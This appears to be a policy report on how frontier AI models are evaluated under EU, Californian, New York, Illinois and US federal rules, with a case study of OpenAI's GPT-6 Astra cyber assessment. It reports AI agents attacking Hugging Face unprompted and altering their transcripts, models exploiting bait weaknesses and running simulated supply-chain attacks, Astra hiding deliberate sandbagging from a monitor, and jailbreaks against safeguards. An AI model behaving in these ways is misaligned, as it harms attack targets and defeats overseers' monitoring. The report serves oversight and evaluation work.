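Showing confidential evidence to outside evaluators partly makes up for not publishing it, because they can confirm that it supports the developer's conclusion. This works less well when the evidence is ambiguous, as METR found much of it to be, because experts who haven't seen it can't offer a different interpretation.

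Delay is a stronger objection to testing at the end of development than to embedding evaluators earlier. A thorough eight-week assessment delays the release by eight weeks if it begins when a model is ready for sale, but if it begins during training, most of the work may be complete before the model is ready. Some delay could also be worthwhile for the company. John Strand, who owns a security firm, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that a model going rogue is a business risk, so oversight helps a company survive.

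There is also a shortage of people who can do this work. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, concludes that even California will need to strengthen its pool of evaluators. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time trying to keep up with internal documents, and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

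Six people can't read everything, but they can learn a lot from a sample. Suppose they read 25,000 transcripts, chosen at random from many millions. If a model misbehaves in one transcript in 10,000, the chance that they miss it is (1 − 1/10,000)²⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 8%. If it misbehaves in one in 100,000, the chance is about 78%. A small team can therefore detect fairly uncommon behaviour by reading a tiny fraction of the record, but it will usually miss the rarest cases, which could still matter at a company that runs millions of agents. AI tools could help the team read more, but it would then be relying on models to judge other models. The calculation assumes that the evaluators draw the sample themselves. If the company chooses which transcripts they receive, they can infer little about the rest, even from 25,000 clean ones.

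## How laws use evaluations

Outside evaluators who depend on a company's invitation see only what the company agrees to show them. A law can require a company to test its models, publish its assessments or open its records to an auditor. By late 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that require at least one of these, while the US federal government had chosen a voluntary scheme with its own test.

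The laws use evaluations for different purposes. The EU's AI Act directly requires companies to evaluate their models. California and New York require companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and Illinois also requires a yearly audit. The federal scheme uses a classified test to identify models that officials want to see before release. How much each can achieve depends on which companies it covers, who writes the test, who judges the result, and what happens to a company that fails.

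### A duty to evaluate

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, although a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate models below that threshold. Publishing a model under an open licence doesn't exempt it, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattacks.

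Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, and Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. A developer that hasn't signed must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that it has another adequate way of complying.

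Suppose the developer in the electricity example has signed the Code and wants to sell its model in Europe. It first writes a framework in which it specifies, among other things, when it will run lighter tests during development, for instance each time the computing used for training passes a certain amount. The developer must complete a full assessment before putting the model on the European market.

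That assessment begins with risk identification. The developer has to consider the Code's four risks (CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and look for others, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights. It then writes scenarios for each risk, which could include the one about the criminal group that wants to black out a region.

In the analysis step, the developer gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, such as how often criminals attack electricity companies. It tests the model, works out how the model could lead to the harm, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate can be a number, a grade or a description in words, so a company may write "low" where SaferAI would calculate a distribution of yearly damage. The developer must also keep monitoring the model after release.

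The developer then decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. For each of the four risks, it normally defines measurable tiers based at least partly on capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. It leaves a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation. It may go ahead only if it judges each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Otherwise, it must either add safeguards and assess the model again, or restrict or withhold the model.

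The company therefore writes the test and is the first to judge the result. It sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, but doesn't need the office's approval for release. The Code sets no general limit on acceptable risk, so one developer could accept $100 million of added expected harm a year and another $1 billion, each with its own justification. The stricter developer would have to withhold a model that added $400 million, while its competitor could release an identical one.

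### The Code's standard for a good test

Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The Commission can check an evaluation against these requirements even though the company chooses the test.

Internal validity means the evidence supports the conclusion within the test itself and doesn't result from a flaw in the method. The trial with 153 novices was carefully designed, but it was too small for a developer to cite as proof that its model didn't help novices.

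External validity means that a test's results carry over to real conditions. They may not if the test covers only one agent or if the model detects that it is being tested.

Reproducibility means that another evaluator who uses the same data, code and conditions gets consistent results. With AI models, this requires running each task many times. If a model succeeds at a task half the time, two evaluators who each run the task once will disagree half the time. If each runs it 100 times, their success rates will usually be within 14 percentage points of each other.

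It is hard to make an evaluation both repeatable and realistic. A fixed question set is easy to repeat but is usually the least like a real attack. A laboratory trial is more realistic, but the developer may withdraw the model before anyone can repeat the trial.

The appendix also requires developers to elicit a model's abilities properly and to use independent external evaluators. A company can skip the external evaluators if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if the company looked for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, describes external testing as an obligation under the AI Act. But Article 55 doesn't mention external evaluators, so the obligation is clearest for companies that have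 signed the Code.

### The Commission's first questions

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion.

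The European Commission normally starts by asking for information. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company that refuses access risks a fine, whereas the UK's AI Security Institute depends on agreements that developers can end.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. In one set, the Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that hadn't published the required summaries of their training data.

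On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order". In extreme cases, he said, the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Virkkunen later said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous shouldn't put it on the market (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

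On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. ECO reports that the AI Office was still analysing the companies' earlier replies. Virkkunen said the Commission could open investigations, but she didn't announce one. The EU's enforcement record is therefore too short to show whether the Commission would reject a developer's evaluation, or what evidence it would need to do so.

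The powers also have limits. A recall can't retrieve every copy of a model that people have downloaded. The Act's duties apply to models on the European market, and its preamble excludes some models that companies use only internally. Virkkunen says that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48. How they apply is clearer for a model that a company plans to release than for one like the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI never intended to release.

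### A duty to follow one's own framework

California's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, builds on the safety frameworks that companies had already begun to publish. It lets developers choose their own tests but makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own framework.

SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the law's duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, has yearly revenue above $500 million.

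A large developer's framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of its internal models. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These requirements address internal models more explicitly than the AI Act does.

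The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
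- by evading the control of its developer or user

The wording on cyberattacks leaves a gap. In the electricity example, a successful attack does $2 billion of damage, well above the limit. But the definition would probably not cover a model that only wrote the damaging program, because the criminals direct the attack themselves. Under the EU's Code, the same scenario would clearly count as cyber offence.

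California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or doesn't comply with its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Lawmakers reduced it from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A company with yearly revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million in about ten and a half minutes. Bad publicity or the discovery of internal documents in a lawsuit might worry a large company more than the penalty.

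SB 53 also lets a company change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it wouldn't have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pause pledge in February 2026. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company that says it "may consider" pausing is much harder to sue than one that says it will pause. Stelling and colleagues found this kind of vagueness before the law took effect.

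New York's RAISE Act copies much of SB 53, including the coverage rules and the definition of catastrophic risk. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), the amended text, requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. Large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, or pay $1,000 for each day they are late. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but includes no test results. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules on reporting and publication. Penalties rise to $3 million after the first violation.

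Smaller developers of frontier models have fewer duties in both states. They must publish basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. But the main penalty clauses in both laws name only large developers, so it is unclear what would happen to a smaller developer that hid an incident.

### Trust but verify

The reasoning behind SB 53 comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which called for a "trust but verify" approach. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) defends and develops this approach. Policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies have much of the expertise and information needed to resolve the uncertainty. The law therefore trusts them to design their own risk management but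 requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, which governments can check and use to write better rules later.

The argument for letting companies choose their own evaluation methods is strongest where nobody knows which test is right. If California had written a biology benchmark into law in 2025, the leading models might have saturated it by now, and changing it would have required another vote. Lawmakers can also compare the different methods that companies choose.

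SB 53 provides much more trust than verification, however. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues describe the law as a first step and accept that California needs better information about serious incidents. (One of them has since joined Anthropic, and another works for the Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' reports.)

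Whistleblowers are an important part of verification under SB 53, which protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents when they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law doesn't list outside evaluators, so it might not protect an employee who told a visiting evaluator about a problem, although other employment laws could apply. That gap could matter in disputes like the one over OpenAI's dismissals in October.

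### A duty to be audited

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It is the only one of the three state laws to do this, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking. It can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the outcome, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. A court might have to decide whether this last rule excludes a firm like Accenture, which runs a joint business group with Anthropic.

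The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure requirements, explains any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. A company that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

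This audit checks compliance, and a company could pass it with a poor test. The law doesn't require the auditor to test the model or to decide whether the threshold is strict enough. Suppose a company promises in its framework to carry out a biology assessment before each release, using whatever method its staff consider appropriate. The staff give the model 50 exam questions and conclude that it is safe. An auditor might criticise the company's internal controls, but could still have to report that the company had kept its promise.

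California has so far regulated AI auditors without requiring companies to be audited. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors with rules on independence, and SB 813, which sets up a voluntary system for accrediting "independent verification organizations". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state can't expect the industry to "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Although audits are optional, Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that having one can help a company limit its legal liability.

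On 18 November, California Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations under which the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The state could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency, and limit the development and use of AI that designs its own successors. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) describes the plan as an attempt to close a federal oversight "gap". The legislature would have to turn these proposals into law.

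### A secret government threshold

Under the federal scheme, the government rather than the company writes the test and judges the result, but companies can decline to take part. President Trump established the scheme in June 2026 through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

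A developer that volunteers can ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order explicitly states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or permit for AI models. A developer can therefore refuse to participate, or release a covered model regardless of what the reviewers find, without violating the order.

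Going by the UK institute's experience, thirty days would be enough for automated tests and some manual work, but full red-teaming or a study with volunteers can take longer. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss risks if the review is too short, the criteria are too narrow or major developers don't take part. It adds that a government store of sensitive model details would attract attackers. The government has also used compulsion outside this voluntary scheme. According to the same paper, the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

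Outsiders can't tell how well the scheme works. The White House completed its framework by early August but still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part, although OpenAI has said it submitted GPT-6 Astra.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. This slightly overstates the director's control, since the Treasury and CISA also help develop the benchmark. But all the participants belong to the government, and none has to show its reasoning to an independent expert.

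Security is a serious reason to keep the tasks and threshold secret. A realistic hacking test needs realistic targets, and foreign intelligence services could learn from the list of tasks which weaknesses the NSA knows about. Secrecy also keeps the tasks out of models' training data and prevents a developer that wants to avoid designation from learning exactly how low its score must be.

But secrecy can hide errors. If the classified benchmark had as many faulty tasks as SWE-bench Verified and the threshold were 85%, even a model that was perfect at hacking could score too low for designation, and outsiders couldn't find the faults.

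The federation proposes a compromise that would keep the tests classified. The Department of Defense would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would separately publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which the order doesn't define.

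Having the centres review the benchmark would answer most of the security argument, because people with clearances can check it without publishing it. However, the centres would be less independent of the government than of the developers, since they work for the agencies whose benchmark they would review. The review would also take time, which could be a problem if the government has only 30 days with a model, but checking the benchmark in advance would avoid most of that delay.

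### Reporting what went wrong

Evaluations can miss a danger or cause an incident, so most of these laws also require companies to report serious failures. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) says no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents.

| Rule | What the company reports | Normal deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
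| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after establishing or reasonably believing that one has occurred | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
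| Illinois SB 315 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after learning enough for a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, calls the difference between California's and New York's usual deadlines a marked departure. That difference could determine whether a report is due before an attack begins. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders understood that agents had taken over a shared internal service. If both laws had been in force and had counted this as a critical safety incident, New York's deadline would have been 30 June, eleven days before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and California's would have been 12 July, during the attack.

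But neither law would clearly have counted it. Both states use the same definition, which covers four kinds of event. Theft of or tampering with a model's weights counts only if it causes death or injury, and the same is true of loss of control over a model. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it involves a disaster on the scale described above. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to produce it does not count.

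The Hugging Face attack injured nobody. OpenAI's agents altered some of their transcripts during a test designed to measure hacking rather than deception, so a lawyer could argue that the last category applied. That argument would depend on whether the alterations showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which no standard test can measure. The analysis for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that actually cause harm. In his September order, Newsom asked experts to consider updating the definition to include events like the Hugging Face attack.

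A wide definition doesn't guarantee good information either. Virkkunen told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO, she added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident has no effect on incidents its monitors miss.

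The public will learn less than the authorities because all three states exempt individual incident reports from public-records laws. The states plan to publish yearly summaries without names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Keeping the reports confidential protects trade secrets and may encourage candour, but it makes it harder for outside researchers to connect an incident with the test that should have predicted it.

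### Where the laws need better tests

| Law or order | Who is covered | Who writes the test | Who judges the result | What can follow from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The developer, to the Code's standard if it has signed | The developer, subject to review by the Commission | Restriction or recall; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
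| California SB 53 | Mainly developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | The developer | The developer; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, for models in New York | The developer | The developer; the attorney general can sue | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | The developer | The developer; from 2028 an auditor checks compliance | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
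| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer | Federal agencies | The NSA director | No penalty |

EU rules demand the most from evaluation science. A developer has to determine that the risk of losing control of its model is acceptable, which requires some confidence about how the model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being tested. Evaluators have no reliable way to establish this for the most capable models, and the popular benchmarks that Prandi and colleagues examined don't cover it. For misuse, the developer needs an upper limit on what attackers could get out of the model, but most tests give a lower limit. The Code's safety margin is meant to cover the difference, but nobody knows how large that margin should be.

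California and New York enforce whatever method the company has chosen, so their laws can work without an agreed test. But a company can then comply fully while using a test that misses the danger. The definition of catastrophic risk also depends on whether a model would "materially contribute" to mass death or damage, which a capability test can't establish by itself.

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have developed such standards for company finances over a long time, but they barely exist for AI safety, so two competent auditors could disagree about whether a company had done enough elicitation to keep a promise to test "rigorously". The audits will be most reliable on questions that auditors can settle by checking records, such as whether a test took place before release and whether the right executive saw the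 result.

The federal order needs a cyber benchmark that stays difficult as models improve. If every new model from a leading developer exceeds the threshold, designation will no longer help officials decide which ones to examine first.

California's November proposals would have state officials make the decisions that SB 53 leaves to companies. To set a baseline standard for biological risk, for example, officials would have to choose a test, decide how much elicitation is enough, and specify the result at which a developer must add safeguards or stop.

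## Cyberattack capability in 2026, from threat model to government review

OpenAI made choices like these about cyberattack risk in 2026, when it evaluated GPT-6 Astra. It chose the tests, decided how much effort to put into drawing out the model's capabilities, and concluded that Astra had reached the highest cyber level in its framework. Despite this finding, it released the model with restrictions. OpenAI published a lot about the tests, less about the decision to release, and almost nothing about the government's review.

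### Threat model and thresholds

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two routes to severe harm. An attacker could use the model, or the model could attack something without a user asking it to, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July. For misuse, OpenAI considers three scenarios: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of industrial control systems or other critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. For each, staff assess how much Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort that attackers need to find flaws, exploit them reliably and keep an intrusion going.

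The blackout in the electricity example would fit the second scenario. OpenAI publishes no estimate of how many groups would try, how often they would succeed today, or how much Astra changes that, so outsiders can judge whether the scenarios are sensible but can't check how likely OpenAI thinks they are.

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels of cyber capability. A model is "High" if it removes an existing bottleneck to large-scale cyberattacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It is "Critical" if it can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human help. (A zero-day exploit is a working method of attacking a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.) A model is also "Critical" if it can devise and carry out a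 new kind of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

The levels differ mainly in how well defended the target is and how much help the model needs. But the definition of Critical doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", or what protections make a system "hardened", so two evaluators could agree on every test result and still disagree about the level. Other companies have similar difficulties. Every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk in its framework. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that thresholds for these threats can be hard to set and evaluate.

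### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The clearest public test of a whole cyberattack comes from the UK's AISI, which built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the network has around 20 machines in four sections, and the model starts without any passwords. The model must explore the network, find weaknesses, steal passwords and move from machine to machine until it controls everything. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

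In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Mythos Preview completed 22. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the attack from start to finish, in 3 of its 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

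Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% Wilson interval is 11% to 60% for 3 successes out of 10, and 31% to 83% for 6 out of 10. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three successes about 37% of the time. Digital Today reported an earlier AISI result of 2 out of 10 for GPT-5.5, where one more success would have raised the estimate from 20% to 30%.

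Even an 11% success rate, the bottom of the interval, would be useful to an attacker. Ten independent attempts would give a 69% chance of at least one success, provided that nobody notices the failures. Nobody notices them in the simulation, which AISI says has no active defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network, which real attackers must first obtain. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it is inside, but that it can't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

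The result could also understate what the model can do. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker with more money could run the model for longer.

AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", is closer to the electricity example because it involves industrial control systems. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer systems that lead to the industrial ones, so its failure to complete the simulation was poor evidence about whether it could damage the equipment, the step that matters most in the example. The newer version completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

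These results don't establish whether a model is High or Critical. Completing an attack on an undefended network is relevant to High, but Critical requires success against hardened targets, which the simulation doesn't include.

AISI also estimates models' time horizons on cyber tasks, using an 80% success rate instead of METR's usual 50%. In November 2025 it estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The newest figures are very uncertain, because only six of the tasks take people eight hours or more and both models complete nearly all of them. When AISI removes its token limit for these tasks, models succeed so often that it can't calculate a figure. The estimates still give governments reason to plan in months rather than years, though AISI says the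 evidence doesn't show when a model will reach any particular threshold.

Some sceptics think people have exaggerated the danger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports their argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its release didn't lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to predictions of immediate disaster, but it's weaker evidence about the models' abilities, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards and attackers may need time to learn how to use such models.

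### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cyberattack capability. Later models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, stayed at that level. On the night of 6 August, after a few days of test results from Astra, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Astra having reached the Critical threshold. The next day, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced this conclusion and its partial pause in work on Astra, and promised to test the model with government agencies and selected safety organisations. On 1 September, OpenAI judged that Astra met the Critical threshold, and it began releasing the model on 3 September.

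The benchmark scores are less informative than they look. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. A model gets full credit for a flaw if any of its five attempts succeeds completely, and some of the flaws may have been in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published one from its training data. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 serious V8 flaws that had become public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did much better on them than GPT-5.6 Sol and also discovered two previously unknown flaws.

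OpenAI's own experts obtained the strongest evidence for the Critical finding. They gave Astra a goal, source code, standard tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents, but none of their own ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the official version's protections, so they told Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. Starting from an ordinary user account, Astra also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

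Outsiders can't repeat these tests, because OpenAI withholds the products' names, their detailed settings and the methods of attack. This is sensible while the flaws may still be unpatched, but it leaves readers unable to resolve even a small inconsistency. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that Astra had combined several flaws to take over the operating system, but wrote in the system card two days later that Astra had used one flaw.

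Irregular, a security company, tested Astra for OpenAI on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included attacks on browsers and mobile phones through previously unknown flaws. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven "Elite" challenges.

Irregular's findings seem to conflict with OpenAI's. Irregular may mean something stricter by "fully hardened" than OpenAI means by "hardened", or OpenAI's experts may have given the model more time and computing power. Either way, OpenAI had to judge whether its two targets were hardened enough and whether success against them, together with the other results, showed that Astra could attack "many" such systems. It chose the stricter level. That choice is easy to defend because wrongly leaving the model at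 High could have done much more harm than adding unneeded safeguards.

### Safeguards against misuse

OpenAI released Astra on the basis that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. One safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests even when a user tries a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. In tests with a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The comparison somewhat favors Astra because, as OpenAI acknowledges, automated attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training, so Astra's refusal rate doesn't only reflect training on familiar attacks.

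A failure rate of 8.5% would be far too high without other protection, because an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers that check conversations and, in higher-risk uses, the model's internal activity for signs of danger. The classifiers pass suspicious material to another model that can block the answer. OpenAI can also apply stricter rules to a suspicious account or close it.

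Astra's strongest cyber functions were initially available only to a small group of testers, and OpenAI planned to extend access to approved defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Defenders write demonstration exploits to check whether a flaw is dangerous. On tasks that involved writing these exploits, OpenAI reports that Astra completed 2.4% with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Astra has the ability even when standard access restricts it, so a thief who took over an approved account could get far more from the model than an ordinary user could. OpenAI includes stolen accounts in its threat model and requires individual members of the programme to turn on extra account security.

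OpenAI warned that the safeguards may also mistakenly slow or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

To test the safeguards, OpenAI ran automated attacks with access to information that ordinary users don't have, such as the model's private reasoning and the safeguard policies. It estimates that one part of this work used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100 chip. The attacks revealed new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them.

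Four outside companies also looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, though they may have found less severe ones. OpenAI doesn't say how many hours the companies spent, so readers can't calculate a limit on how often a real attacker might succeed. Attackers have beaten OpenAI's earlier defences. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of harmful request, got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

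### Safeguards against the model's own actions

OpenAI relies mainly on alignment to prevent attacks that no user requested, and uses a monitor as a second layer of defense. To test alignment, it gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and left a weakness in the surrounding system as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to exploit the weakness in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

AISI's finding is less reassuring. It reported on 28 September that Astra carried out simulated supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two findings could both be right, because OpenAI designed its test around an incident it had just investigated, and a model that behaves well in that situation may not do so in another. OpenAI had added a warning to the system card on 9 September that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

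The monitor reads Astra's reasoning and actions while the model works, so harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. For some requests through OpenAI's API, it can send an alert but can't automatically pause the conversation. Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it reveals in its reasoning. OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing it on purpose. A monitor that read only their reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors and nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly.

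This weakens the more reassuring findings in the same system card, that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. It doesn't undermine the Critical finding, because a model can't fake a working exploit. The experiment shows only that Astra can hide deliberate errors when told to, not that it has done so on its own.

For the system card, AISI also examined Astra's reasoning and found that Astra followed instructions about how to write it in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI didn't have time to complete its tests of Astra as an agent, so it had less evidence about whether Astra could evade a monitor in practice.

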